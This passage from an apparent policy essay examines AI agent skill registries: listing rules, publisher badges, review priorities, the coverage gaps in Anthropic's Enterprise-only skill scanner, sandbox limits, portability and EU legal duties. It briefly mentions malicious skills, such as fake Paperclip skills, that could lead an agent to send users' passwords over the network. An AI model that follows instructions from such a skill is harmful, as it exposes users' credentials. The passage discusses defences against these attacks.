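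Listing requirements are also easier for large makers to meet. Anthropic requires anyone who lists an MCP server in its directory to provide a verified contact, a support channel for users, a test account with sample data and at least three working examples. They must also fix problems within a reasonable time. A company like Stripe probably has most of this already, while a hobbyist would have to set it up and keep answering complaints about a server they give away for free.

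Verifying publishers would help with impersonation, such as the fake Paperclip skills, but it doesn't show that a skill is safe. It also draws users away from unverified makers. *Raising the Bar* (2023) studied a rule change that made eBay's seller badge stricter. Its evidence from hundreds of product categories supports a model in which a badge's strictness changes the distribution of quality in the market. Rankings can have similar effects. Skiti, Luo and Lin (2022), in *When More is Less*, argue that sorting sellers by rating may raise a platform's overall quality by keeping low-quality sellers from joining, but may also reduce variety.

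Reviewing the riskiest and most popular skills first protects the most users for a given amount of work. But a new maker's skill may then go unreviewed because few people use it, and few people may use it because nobody has reviewed it. A registry could set aside some of its reviewers' time for randomly chosen new skills. It could also cap each unreviewed skill at 500 users until somebody has reviewed it. This would limit the damage from a malicious skill, but it would also delay a legitimate one that suddenly became popular.

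### Who gets Anthropic's malware scan

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only for companies on its Enterprise plan. This is correct for the scanner that examines skills and plugins on upload. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms that only Enterprise plans include this scanner, at no extra cost, and that it is on by default for organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October.

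However, the report's claim is too broad if applied to all of Anthropic's checks. A small company that installs a plugin from Anthropic's own directory benefits from the basic review that every listed plugin gets. The company does not get a scan of skills that its employees find elsewhere and upload.

Enterprise customers don't get complete protection either. The scanner doesn't check MCP servers, skills that people create with Claude, or anything already in use when the customer turned scanning on. It also isn't available to organisations with certain privacy arrangements, such as those that don't let Anthropic retain their data. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, the scanner doesn't cover skills uploaded through the API.

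According to Novaknown, the Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats, so a company with ten employees would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. Otherwise, it can read the files itself. On the cheaper Team plan, administrators can see the names of skills that employees create but not their contents. Microsoft, by contrast, scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace for free.

The cost of scanning probably doesn't explain the restriction, since the cheaper AI scanners in the earlier tests could read 85,000 skills for about $100. Dealing with the results may cost more. When the Enterprise scanner blocks a skill, somebody with the right permission can override the block, but a small company may have nobody qualified to make that decision. The company would still be better off knowing that a scanner had found something.

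### Limits on the user's side

Users can also restrict what a skill can do. If an agent has no internet access, a malicious skill can't make it send passwords there, however many skills the registry lists. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Enhances Claude Code Security with a Plugin to Detect Risky Code* describes a sandbox in Claude Code that limits access to files and networks. Novaknown mentions settings that stop skills from running commands or limit which marketplaces developers can install plugins from.

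These limits also disable legitimate skills. Many skills on ClawHub run commands or use the network, so a company that forbids both loses much of what the registry offers. If the company allows exceptions, someone has to decide on each one.

Anthropic's guide for companies has an eight-step checklist for reviewing a skill, which starts with reading every file. It also recommends setting agents to use a specific version, because otherwise an update uploaded by anyone in the workspace takes effect immediately. If 1,000 companies each spend an hour carefully reviewing the same skill, they spend 1,000 hours on work that a registry could have done once. Even with a registry review, companies would still have to check how the skill fits with their own data and other skills.

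To reduce crowding in the installed library, the guide also advises companies to give each department only the skills it needs and to stop adding more when the assistant gets worse at choosing among them. A single API request can include at most 20 skills. Employees whose work spans several departments lose the most from these limits, since they may need skills from more than one set.

### Taking skills elsewhere

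Portability relieves crowding by making it easier to leave. In the earlier example, a rival that offered a surplus of $2.50 a month drew subscribers away from the $4 assistant until 2.5 million remained. Suppose switching also costs the equivalent of $1.50 a month, because people have to rebuild their skills. Subscribers then stay until their surplus falls to $1, which leaves about 2.8 million of them. Removing the switching cost would lead another 300,000 to leave and improve the service for the rest.

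Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* announced in December 2025 that the skill format had become an open standard, and a foundation took over the format in October 2026. Anthropic had already donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Handing a standard to a foundation makes it harder for one company to change the format in its own favour.

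A skill written in a shared format may not work equally well in every assistant. Willison called the original specification tiny and "quite heavily under-specified". For example, it lets each assistant store extra information that the standard doesn't define, so a skill could depend on something another assistant ignores. He and colleagues point out that users may also have built up stored memories with one provider, which are harder to move than a text file.

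Portability gives makers a larger potential audience, but their rivals gain one too. It also weakens a registry's reason to pay for careful review, because another registry can copy the skills that passed. If an assistant falls below its critical mass, subscribers who can take their skills with them will leave sooner.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, registry operators probably have legal duties even if they don't develop models. The Digital Services Act applies to services that store content for other people, which seems to include public skill registries. These services must let people report illegal content and deal with the reports. A service that knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability. Larger platforms have further duties, such as handling complaints from people whose content they remove.

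The act doesn't require an operator to search everything it stores for illegal content. A registry can therefore often wait for reports, but the Paperclip skills showed that a malicious skill can collect many installations before anyone reports it.

Contracts can shift more of the work and financial risk to makers. Anthropic reserves the right to test or remove anything in its directories but says it is "not obligated to monitor" what makers submit. Makers must investigate reports of security problems and cover Anthropic's losses from claims about their software, even if they give it away.
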